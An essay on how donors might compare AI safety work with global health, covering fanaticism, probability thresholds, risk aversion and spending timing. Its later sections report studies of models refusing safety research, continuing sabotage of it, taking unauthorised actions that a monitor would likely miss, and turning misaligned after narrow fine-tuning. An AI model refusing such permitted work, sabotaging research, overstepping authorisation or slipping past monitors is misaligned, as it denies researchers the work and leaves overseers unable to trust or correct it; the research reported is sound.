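*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an essay from December 2025, responds that nobody should be so sure the risk will stay high. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever make extinction practically impossible, and only a 10% chance that nothing else would kill us before then. Preventing a catastrophe would then be 100 times less valuable than a simple estimate implies. The essay argues that this makes little difference when the possible future contains 10⁵² people. It makes the same argument about falling birth rates. If there is even a 1% chance that people will eventually choose to create as many happy lives as they can, the expected number of future people falls by another factor of 100 but is still vast.

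One commenter objected that this changes the argument. The original version depended on a dangerous technology and a large number of future people. The new one also depends on the technology being able to remove every other danger if people use it well, and on a small chance that they then choose to have enormous numbers of descendants. Someone who doubts that superintelligent AI is possible has little reason to accept these additions. A second commenter responded to the essay's suggestion that the future might contain infinite value. They argued that if a small chance of infinite value counts in favour of one action, it counts in favour of every action, because none rules it out.

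The essay is right about how averages work, though. Suppose a donor is 99% sure of a constant 20% risk and assigns the remaining 1% probability to Bostrom's future of 10¹⁶ lives. The 99% contributes about 50 billion lives to the average and the 1% contributes 10¹⁴, or 2,000 times as many. Thorstad's models lower the average only for a donor who is almost certain of them, and such certainty about the next billion years would be hard to justify.

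The donor's entire ranking now depends on the 1% figure, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish it from 0.1% or 0.001%. Thorstad suspects that if published estimates missed three important considerations, they have probably missed others. Saving children from malaria also has effects in the distant future, which none of these comparisons include.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Karnofsky had to distinguish his own argument from Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and says he will use magic to repay you many times over. You are nearly certain that he is lying. But as long as you give his claim some fixed probability above zero, he can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* uses the case to show where maximizing expected value can lead.

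Philosophers call the underlying principle fanaticism. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines it as the claim that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is some greater benefit that is better to have at that probability than the first is to have for sure. In an example from Greaves and MacAskill, you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways for their case to fail.

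Wilkinson (2020, *In defense of fanaticism*) accepts the gamble because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One of his arguments proceeds by small steps. Most people would swap a guaranteed benefit for a 99% chance of one ten times as large. They would presumably swap again if the probability fell by another 1% of its value and the benefit grew tenfold. With these invented numbers, the probability reaches one in a trillion after about 2,750 swaps. To avoid ending up there, a person has to refuse a swap that looks just as attractive as the ones before it.

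Rejecting fanaticism has odd consequences. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper compares a chance of a payoff worth 10 to the power of ten billion with a very slightly higher chance of a payoff worth 0.0000001. Someone who rejects fanaticism and thinks that multiplying every payoff by the same number shouldn't change a ranking must sometimes choose the slightly higher chance of the tiny payoff. Another way to reject fanaticism is to let extra value count for less the more value the world already contains, but a donor who does this might have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt before choosing a charity.

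In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas turn the series of swaps into a trilemma. A person who makes every swap is reckless, or equivalently a fanatic. A person who refuses one is timid, because at that point no increase in the benefit, however large, makes up for a slightly lower probability. The only other option is to say that each gamble is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. That gives up transitivity, the rule that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

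Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some of these arguments refute only the less plausible ways of rejecting fanaticism, and that the rest cause trouble for fanatics as well. One problem for fanatics is the St Petersburg game, in which a player flips a coin until it lands tails and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected payout, so the total is infinite. A person who cares only about expected payouts would give any finite sum to play, and after winning would give back the winnings, whatever the amount, to play again.

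Tarsney (2026) concludes in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. This seems the most reasonable reading of the debate, since every consistent position has strange implications. On this view, a donor who declines to stake everything on 10²⁴ future people need not be making a mistake.

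### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The simplest way to avoid paying the mugger is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this rule in 2019. In *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024), Petra Kosonen objects that people who follow it will pay for trades that leave them worse off.

Suppose you ignore any chance below one in a million, and you hold a ticket with a 1% chance of winning a gamble. The gamble has a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving a vast number of lives. Overall, the ticket's chance of saving them is 1 in 10 million, so you ignore it and pay $1 to exchange the ticket for one with a 1% chance of saving a thousand people for certain. If that ticket wins, the original gamble would now have a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving the larger number, which is above your threshold. You then pay another $1 to exchange the thousand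 certain lives for the gamble. You now hold the same gamble you would have had if you had kept the first ticket, but you have spent $2.

A threshold also gives different answers depending on how finely the possibilities are divided. A 1% risk of catastrophe is well above a threshold of one in a million. But if that risk is divided into 100,000 equally likely ways for the catastrophe to happen, each has a probability of one in ten million, and ignoring every one that falls below the threshold would mean ignoring the whole risk.

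For AI, it is easy to apply the threshold to the wrong probability. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.5%, and $1 billion of safety work removes 1% of it. There are then three figures that someone might call "the probability":

- The catastrophe happens with a probability of 1 in 200.
- The $1 billion averts it with a probability of 1 in 20,000.
- A given $1 million of that money averts it with a probability of 1 in 20 million.

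With a threshold of one in a million, a government deciding on the whole $1 billion would spend it, while a donor with $1 million would treat the gift as worthless. A thousand such donors would all keep their money, although together they could have the same effect as the government. A donor would also judge a large gift differently if it were split into instalments. This is a strong reason not to apply the threshold to one person's share of the effect.

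Applying the threshold to the probability of the catastrophe itself avoids the problem. A *Summary* of an earlier paper by Tarsney points out that doom and survival both already have a considerable chance, and our choices shift probability from one to the other. The $1 million lowers the risk of catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.499995%. Both figures are far above any sensible threshold, so the difference between them counts. The mugger's reward falls below the threshold because the probability of receiving it is minuscule whatever you do.

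A threshold on outcomes would still remove some of the largest numbers in this debate. Greaves and MacAskill note that a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system is enough by itself to produce their low estimate of 10¹⁸ people. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million would drop that scenario but still count the eight billion people now alive. In the example, $1 million saves 400 of them in expectation, at $2,500 each, before counting anyone in the far future.

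Greaves and MacAskill compare these probabilities with everyday risks. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and wearing a helmet for the ride isn't considered fanatical. Their $1 billion of AI safety work has a higher chance, 1 in 100,000, of preventing a catastrophe. They are less sure the comparison works for individual donors, since a $10,000 gift has only a one-in-ten-billion chance. Wearing a seatbelt for a one-mile drive lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, but perhaps people wear seatbelts for other reasons.

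The philosopher Huw Price answers the charge of Pascal's mugging more directly. In *Big bang, low bar*, he argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He accepts that this rule could forbid almost anything if people took every alarming claim seriously, but says that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are "very far from tiny". He suggests commercial aviation's record, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. A 0.5% risk is 50,000 times that limit. Even the superforecasters' 0.01% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, among the lowest figures in the earlier forecasts, is 1,000 times the limit.

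Price is right that AI risk is not a Pascal's mugging, as long as the probability in question is that of the catastrophe. But his reply doesn't address the tiny probability of a future with 10²⁴ people. A donor can accept what he says about AI and still refuse to decide the ranking by that number.

### Donors who dislike risk

Expected value doesn't account for donors who prefer a safe gain to a gamble with the same average. Rethink Priorities therefore modelled how risk aversion changes the ranking of causes, and found that the effect depends on what donors are averse to.

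Some people want above all to avoid the worst states of the world, so they give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify, and good outcomes less. Others, like the donor in Rethink Priorities' twelve scenarios, give extra weight to the chance that their own gift does nothing or causes harm. According to Clatterbuck, aversion to the worst outcomes generally favours work on existential risk, while aversion to making no difference favours global health.

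These attitudes lead to very different valuations of the gifts in the example above. A $1 million gift to AI safety saves 400 lives in expectation, and the same sum spent on mosquito nets saves 200, at $5,000 per life. One simple way to model risk aversion is to square the probability of the better outcome. For a donor averse to bad outcomes, the better outcome is a world that avoids catastrophe. Its probability is 99.5%, which squares to about 99%, as if the risk were 1% instead of 0.5%. Reducing the risk therefore counts about double, so the gift to AI safety is worth roughly 800 lives, compared with 200 for nets.

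A donor who is averse to making no difference squares the chance that the gift averts the catastrophe. One in 20 million becomes one in 400 trillion, and the gift is worth 0.00002 lives. Nets are still worth about 200 lives because they are almost certain to help somebody, so the same formula, with the same probabilities, now ranks nets above the gift, reversing the earlier order.

Squaring is a severe rule for very small probabilities, and a milder one would give a less extreme result. But aversion to making no difference has the same defect as a threshold on individual gifts, because a thousand cautious donors can each turn down something that would be worth funding together. It also seems to reflect concern for the donor more than for the people who need help. Clatterbuck herself has become less inclined towards it. An aversion to bad outcomes is easier to defend in someone who cares about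 others, and it doesn't depend on a vast future. Rethink Priorities points out that this aversion makes people less willing to gamble on a tiny chance of an astronomically good result.

A third kind of aversion is to ambiguity. Many people would rather bet on an urn known to hold 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. This attitude also favours charities that distribute nets, because there is good evidence about their odds of success and very little about those of AI safety work. Clatterbuck was more averse to ambiguity after the project, having seen how much depended on whether a probability was one in a million or one in a billion. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an altruist should mind uncertainty about how the world will turn out, not about how much difference their own actions make. The risk of extinction is already very uncertain, and they see no reason to think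 that working to reduce it makes it more uncertain.

Even donors who mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes shouldn't back every project meant to prevent extinction. A project that might raise the risk looks especially bad to them, and a lasting dictatorship that uses AI to keep people miserable could be worse than extinction. Clatterbuck's tentative ranking of AI projects puts governance and evaluations first, because they look fairly safe under all three kinds of aversion. A pause in development ranks lower, because less scrupulous developers might use it to get ahead, and designing new kinds of AI agent ranks last.

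## Acting now or waiting

Someone who gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years may still expect it eventually. Suppose they also give it a 50% chance of arriving in the thirty years after that. Safety work done today could help in either case, though some of it will be out of date by the later period. If $1 million of work does one unit of good when transformative AI arrives within ten years, then:

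> Expected value of acting now = 0.10 × 1 + 0.50 × share of today's effect that lasts

| Share of today's effect that lasts | Value from early arrival | Value from later arrival | Total | Early arrival's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 67% |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 29% |

A donor who looks only ten years ahead therefore misses a third of the value if a tenth of the effect lasts, and most of it if half lasts. This can change which use of the money ranks higher. In the earlier example, safety work beat a $5,000-per-life charity only if transformative AI had at least an 8% chance of arriving, so a donor who put the chance at 3% preferred the charity. If that donor also expects a 50% chance in the following thirty years, and a tenth of today's effect lasts until then, safety work is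 worth as much as it would be at 8% (0.03 + 0.50 × 0.1), which ties it with the charity. This calculation treats a death in thirty years as being as bad as a death now.

### Saving the money

The donor could instead invest the $1 million at a real return of 5% a year, growing it to $1.63 million after ten years. If transformative AI arrives before then, the savings achieve nothing. With a 0.50 chance that it arrives later, and assuming a dollar still does as much good then as it does now, saving has an expected value of 0.50 × 1.63, or 0.81. That is more than five times the value of acting now if a tenth of today's effect lasts, and more than twice if half lasts.

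A dollar will probably do less good by then, because other people will have worked on the problem too. Under logarithmic returns, if the later case gets ten times as much work as the early one, saving is worth only 0.08. The lasting part of today's work also loses nine tenths of its value, but today's work keeps its full value in the early case, so acting now is worth 0.105 if a tenth of its effect lasts and 0.125 if half does. Acting now is better than saving if the later case gets more than about 7.6 times as much work as the early one and a tenth lasts, or more than 5.6 times as much and half lasts.

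Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for a similar ratio. He was comparing work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away:

> Value of early-case work ÷ value of later-case work = ratio of the probabilities × ratio of how well people can aim the work × (total work in the later case ÷ total work in the early case)

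The median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together, they make extra work on the early case worth about 3.3 times as much as extra work on the later case, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. The result depends heavily on the third median, and the five answers behind it ranged from 1.4 to 30. If 1.4 replaces the 10 and the other medians stay the same, the ratio falls to about 0.46, and extra work on the later case is worth more.

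Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work attracts more work. If the field grows exponentially in this way, adding 1% to it today leaves it 1% larger whenever transformative AI arrives, so the larger number of later researchers no longer makes work on the later case less valuable. Using the same researchers' estimates, this model valued work on the later case at about one and a half times work on the early case. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models.

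Recruitment and training are therefore an alternative to saving. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the effective altruism movement's historical growth at 10% to 25% a year. Over ten years, that multiplies resources by 2.6 to 9.3, compared with 1.63 for the investment. Growth that fast may not continue, but recruits can also do some good if transformative AI comes early, whereas saved money can only if someone spends it in time.

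### Reasons to start early

The main reason to prepare for early arrival is that few other people are doing so. *Timelines to what*, an essay in the newsletter Multiplier, tries to quantify this. It estimates that 15% of the important decisions about AI will come before 2029 and 40% after 2036. It then counts work on the pre-2029 decisions three times as heavily as work on those from 2029 to 2036, and work on the post-2036 decisions a third as heavily. This raises the pre-2029 share from 15% to 44% and lowers the post-2036 share from 40% to 13%.

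The weights imply a ninefold difference between the earliest and latest cases, close to the tenfold median in Cotton-Barratt. But they don't strongly confirm that figure, because they come from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey inside Coefficient Giving, and the essay says they could be completely wrong.

Research may also take time that money can't shorten. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord compared it to building a skyscraper, where nobody can build the tenth floor before the ninth. He was less sure of this reason for starting early than of his others, and the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

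Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. A regulator caps the monthly risk of losing control of AI at roughly 1%. Without protection, the final system's risk would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve that risk nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab puts all its computing power into safety, for a total of about 17 months. Development at full speed takes 18 months, and the regulator allows at most 12 months of delay because a rival would otherwise catch up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline.

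Those inputs are the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of research removes. Even if they are right, they imply starting a year or two ahead rather than ten. But a donor who doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive can't plan to start two years before it. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events are under way, when only crude responses will be possible. His median estimate for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three years away to a hundred.

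When a choice can't be undone, waiting gives society time to learn about the risk before committing. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) asks how quickly society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In the paper's illustration, the chance of disaster is 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes an average of 20 years to appear. Half of the industries using the technology at that point can't stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the 20% falls to about 13% after ten years and 3% after forty. The best policy is to start with the industries where the damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises economic growth from 2% to 2.6% a year.

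If growth rises to 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A faster-growing technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and a delay loses a smaller share of the gains because they stretch so far into the future. Private firms would adopt the technology sooner than is best for society because they don't bear all the damage.

This argument supports delaying the use of AI, but not safety work. Slower adoption gives researchers more time, which helps only if they use it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone adopts the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, some early adoption becomes more attractive. Bostrom (2026) adds that during a delay, people alive now could die of things that advanced AI might have prevented. Counting only their interests, he often finds it best to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before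 full deployment.

### Reasons to wait

Later researchers will know which problems matter. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may discover that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem. Writing for the Global Priorities Project, Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. That matches the row in the table above where a tenth of today's effect lasts. But he thought an hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

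Later researchers will also have more advanced systems to study, and may be able to use AI for much of the work. Forethought points out that a funder could "hire" as many copies of a capable AI researcher as it could afford, without having to find and train people. Partly for this reason, it concludes that people who can do useful research now should concentrate on scenarios in which transformative AI arrives early, while funders have more influence if it arrives later. Money is easier to save for later than a researcher's working years, so this division makes sense even among people who agree on when transformative AI is likely to arrive.

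Models differ on how quickly funders should spend. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, found that the best average rate over the rest of the decade was between about 5% and 35% of capital a year. They thought funders were then spending at most 3%. Assuming safety was hard, the best rate was about 35% if AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and about 5% if it had a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model, in which the best rate never exceeds 5% even if AGI is likely to come early, but warns that the model is wrong in its details.

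The person in the example reaches a 50% chance after about 34 years, slightly later than the latest date in Cook and Corlouer. This person should therefore probably spend at the low end of the range, which still means spending something every year. A moderate mistake also looks tolerable. In most of the cases Cook and Corlouer tried, the best schedule did only 5% to 15% better than spending each year's investment returns and leaving the capital alone.

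Saved money may also have some value if transformative AI comes early. Cook and Corlouer model a "fire alarm", a short period when funders know that AGI is about to arrive. The outcome improved by 36% when funders could spend a tenth of their money in the final six months. But the alarm also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, so it isn't a reason to save more.

### Whether someone will solve the problem anyway

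The strongest case for waiting would be that the problem needs no extra effort. In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed four people who were fairly optimistic about this. One of them, Rohin Shah, summarised the conversations in the Alignment Newsletter. He thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even if people especially concerned about the long-term future did nothing more. He expected problems to appear in weaker systems first, and AI developers to fix them because nobody wants an AI that works against its owner. Adam Gleave also thought AI researchers were neglecting safety mainly because it seemed premature, and gave about a 10% chance that the problem was as hard as the most pessimistic researchers believed.

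In 2019, Paul Christiano argued that the case for disaster could fail in several independent ways. There might be no problem, a little effort might fix it, or people might agree not to build dangerous systems. He still estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and thought a concerted effort could halve that loss. His estimate of the loss was lower than pessimists', but he considered the work very valuable because so few people were doing it. These estimates may not be anyone's current view. Christiano also said he would become more worried if an AI system were caught behaving well only until it had a chance to do otherwise.

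A donor should count this optimism only once. The 5% chance of catastrophe in the earlier example already allows for the precautions people will take anyway. Shah's 90% leaves a risk of up to 10%, twice the figure in that example. If a donor starts from 5% and then cuts the value of safety work by nine tenths because developers will probably solve the problem, they have counted the same precautions twice.

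The optimism matters for timing because it depends on having warnings and time to respond to them. Shah gave a 70% chance of doom, with much less confidence, if AI improved in a sudden jump. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if transformative AI arrives within ten years but only 1% if it arrives later. Any effect in the later case is then worth a fifth as much. If half of today's effect lasts, acting now is worth 0.15 and saving is worth 0.16, so saving's large lead almost disappears even before allowing for a more crowded field.

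Robin Hanson was the most sceptical of the four. He thought transformative AI was probably centuries away, and that effort would be far more useful once there was a concrete design to work on. He wanted perhaps a hundred people to keep watch and everyone else to save their resources. He also feared that thousands of enthusiasts predicting doom would teach the public to ignore later warnings. The field now has roughly ten to twenty times as many researchers as he proposed, so a donor who shares his view should not fund more.

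### Whether a 10% chance this decade is enough

In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, Bouchard (2025) argued that AGI was nowhere near and that effective altruists had staked too much on it. A commenter, Mjreard, agreed that many of them expected it too soon, but replied that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade was enough to justify their current efforts. Those efforts involved only a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year, and Mjreard thought nobody else was doing effective work on the problem.

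Another commenter, Arepo, objected that the answer depends not only on the 10% figure but also on the chance of transformative AI arriving after this decade, the yearly risk of other catastrophes, and how much lasting damage those would do. Arepo gave 1% to 2% a year as a pessimistic but reasonable estimate of that risk, and suggested that a collapse of civilisation might be nearly half as bad as extinction, because the survivors would find it harder to rebuild.

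Over ten years, the risk of collapse from other catastrophes adds up to between 9.6% and 18%. If each collapse counts as half an extinction, the expected loss equals a 4.8% to 9.1% chance of extinction. A 10% chance of transformative AI with a 5% chance of causing extinction comes to 0.5%. On these figures, AI safety work has to remove about 10 to 18 times as large a share of its risk per dollar to match work on the other catastrophes. Arepo named nuclear disarmament as one such rival for the money. Mjreard answered that spending on disarmament also has an opportunity cost, in the 10% of cases where transformative AI arrives. That is true, and a comparison of expected values includes both opportunity costs, but Mjreard's point doesn't show which use of the money is better.

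Other catastrophes matter more when the estimated chance of transformative AI is low, because they have more time to happen first. Someone who expects transformative AI in about 34 years and accepts Arepo's estimate of yearly risk should put the chance of another catastrophe before then at 29% to 50%. If such a catastrophe would also destroy the donor's savings, the expected value of ten years of investment would fall from 1.63 to between 1.33 and 1.47.

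A third commenter, David T, pointed out that a 10% chance of danger doesn't justify every response to it. A pause in AI development might hold back systems that would never have become dangerous and would have helped medical research.

Arepo also argues that if developers scale up current methods enormously and the decade still passes without transformative AI, that is evidence against those methods, and the 50% estimate for the next thirty years should probably come down. Money already spent on AI safety would then be less likely to prove useful, while a donor who had saved some could move it to nuclear disarmament.

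## Whether technical work on narrow and present systems carries over

Ranking catastrophe against present-day harm matters less if the same work reduces both. A method developed for present systems carries over if it still works on transformative AI. Nobody can check that directly yet, so the best evidence is how well safety methods and findings from earlier AI systems have held up on later ones.

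They could carry over by four routes:

- Developers keep using the same training methods, so a fix for those methods stays useful.
- Failures appear early in small and fairly harmless forms, which gives researchers time to study them.
- Tools such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, keep working as models grow.
- Safer models help people do the later safety research.

Although narrow systems have a longer record, all four are more plausible for present general-purpose models, because transformative AI will probably be more like a chatbot than a program that labels photographs.

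### Two cases from narrow systems

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else, and in every training level the coin was at the far right. The agent learned the wrong goal. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

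The success rate alone could have hidden this by suggesting that the agent was pursuing the coin. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent that cycled at random through rightward moves got it in 55.50%.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the goal the agent learned. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. A maze game required more variation in training. The agent was supposed to find a piece of cheese, but it kept heading for the top right corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large part of the maze.

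If two goals earn the same reward in training, good behaviour in training can't show which one a system has learned. That warning carries over well to general-purpose models, but the fix does so less well, because someone has to know which coincidence to remove from training. In CoinRun it was the position of one coin, but nobody has a list of all the coincidences in a general-purpose model's training.

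Image classifiers have an even longer history. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers have worked on the problem for more than a decade, and their main defence is adversarial training:

> Choose the model that minimises the average, over all training images, of the largest error that any allowed change can cause

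The trainer repeatedly searches for the most damaging small change to each image and trains the classifier to classify the altered image correctly. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safetywashing* that some methods have made models markedly more robust without necessarily making them more capable. That matters to a donor because ordinary AI development might not have produced the same improvement.

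The procedure carries over to chatbots. Testers look for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and developers train the model to resist them. But robustness to small changes in an image doesn't give a chatbot the same protection, because an attacker can write anything. A donor who funded the image work ten years ago helped later researchers learn how to search for failures, but didn't give them a defence they could reuse unchanged.

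### Training methods that stay in use

Learning from human feedback is a clear example of a method that carried over to later systems. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Paul Christiano began working on this method at OpenAI in 2017 for safety reasons, before the team had a working version for language models. The company later used it to train ChatGPT.

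A harder test is whether a fix made for one model works on others. Researchers have tried this with emergent misalignment, in which extra training on one narrow kind of bad output makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, asked models to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model given extra training on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model given extra training on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

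Schreiber and Goldstein gave 12 open models this extra training twice, with different random seeds, and saved copies during training. They found seven cases of emergent misalignment across five models. In five of the seven, stopping early left no measurable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill the training was meant to teach. In the other two, the models kept 75% and 87%.

That is good evidence that a simple fix can work on models of different sizes from different developers, but the fix may be incomplete. Qwen3-235B, one of the models whose training was stopped early, behaved much like its fully trained version when the researchers used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

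### Failures that appear early

The same experiment gives less reason to expect early warnings from small models. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, and they were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A researcher who had only small models might have concluded that insecure code was harmless.

Much smaller models do show the problem when the training data is different. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied a 3-billion-parameter model that gave misaligned answers 39% to 51% of the time after extra training on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. Failures in small models are therefore a real warning, though their absence is weak evidence that larger models are safe.

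In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models extra training on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ substantially in which behaviours had changed. A fix that lowers the overall rate in a small model might therefore miss the behaviour that matters most in a larger one.

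### Interpretability on larger models

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of the problem inside GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after training on bad advice and tested what each one did.

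One feature was especially active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Monitoring the feature could also reveal a problem earlier than ordinary tests. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the models still scored zero for misalignment. Visible misalignment appeared only when bad examples made up at least 25% of the health data or 75% of the code.

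Once a model was misaligned, about 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring misalignment down to 0.1%. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to reverse.

Haseeb and Tahir also found a small set of components that mattered in their much smaller model. They looked at attention heads, which move information between parts of a text. In the version trained on financial advice, replacing the output of five heads with that of the original model cut misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5%. Three of the five heads were the same in all three versions.

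These results suggest that interpretability can work on both small and large models, but neither team found a feature in a small model and then used it to fix a larger one. Wang and colleagues also had an easier task than an investigator would have with transformative AI, because they already knew which misbehaviour to look for and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. That comparison would not be as clean for a model that had learned to deceive people gradually over its whole training.

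### Models as research assistants

Safer models could also help with research on their successors, provided they don't undermine it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would do so in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They had four models each work as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research.

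Souly and colleagues found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with safety research. Training a model to avoid dangerous subjects can make it less useful to people who study them.

In a later round, UK AISI found almost no refusals from two newer models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. It again found no model that began sabotage unprompted. But when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

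The drop in refusals helps later research. The 7% matters less than it may seem, because something first has to start the sabotage. Still, refusals are obvious to researchers, so a team could have half its requests refused and still trust the results of the other half, whereas one successful act of sabotage could make an unsafe system look safe.

### Judges who know less than the model

Learning from human feedback depends on people recognising good answers. If AI becomes much better at a task than the people rating its answers, they may reward answers that only look good, and the method could fail when it is most needed.

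*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied a version of this problem that researchers can test now. A weaker model replaces the human judge and supplies the training labels for a stronger one. Researchers hope the stronger model can already do the task and needs the labels only to learn what people want, so it won't copy all the weaker model's mistakes.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyzes when a strong student model trained on a weaker teacher's labels should outperform the teacher. In one setting, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 10 units and the student differs from it by 3, the student's error is at most 7. A student that copies its teacher exactly does no better than the teacher, which is why too much training on weak labels can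 be harmful. The main limits on the student's performance are the teacher's quality and the training objective.

So a weak judge doesn't necessarily make the method useless. But the comparison with human judges may be too optimistic, because general-purpose models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and human mistakes might be easier for them to copy than a small model's mistakes.

Judges can also fail before AI surpasses people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a company test. The monitoring system that reviews such tests afterwards would probably not have flagged the actions, because the model's reasoning contained invalid excuses that made them seem acceptable.

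### Safety scores that rise with capability

A donor also needs to know how much a safety score would have improved anyway. Ren and colleagues collected 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of general abilities such as mathematics and common sense. They combined these into one capability score per model, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. Then they checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

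Researchers often treat MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as measures of alignment, but both were about as closely correlated with general ability as tests of general ability were with one another. MT-Bench, which uses AI judges to estimate how much people would like a model's answers, had a 78.7% correlation with general ability. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, had a 62.1% correlation. The average correlation among the general-ability tests was 67.5%.

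Suppose a safety score rises from 60 to 80 between two generations of a model, and greater capability alone would have raised it to 76. A donor who paid for safety research in between can take credit for at most 4 of the 20 points.

This doesn't show that alignment research achieves nothing. People like competent answers, so any measure of what people like will partly track competence. The benchmarks may also not measure what safety researchers care about, such as whether a model that behaves well in conversation would behave badly when it controls something important. A low correlation with capability rules out capability gains as the explanation for a rising score but, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't make a benchmark good.

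### Safety work that speeds up AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models safer, but it also made them more useful and easier to sell. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano considered whether this had done more harm than good. He thought researchers needed to try the simple solution before they could make progress on harder ones. He thought other methods worked nearly as well commercially, and guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days.

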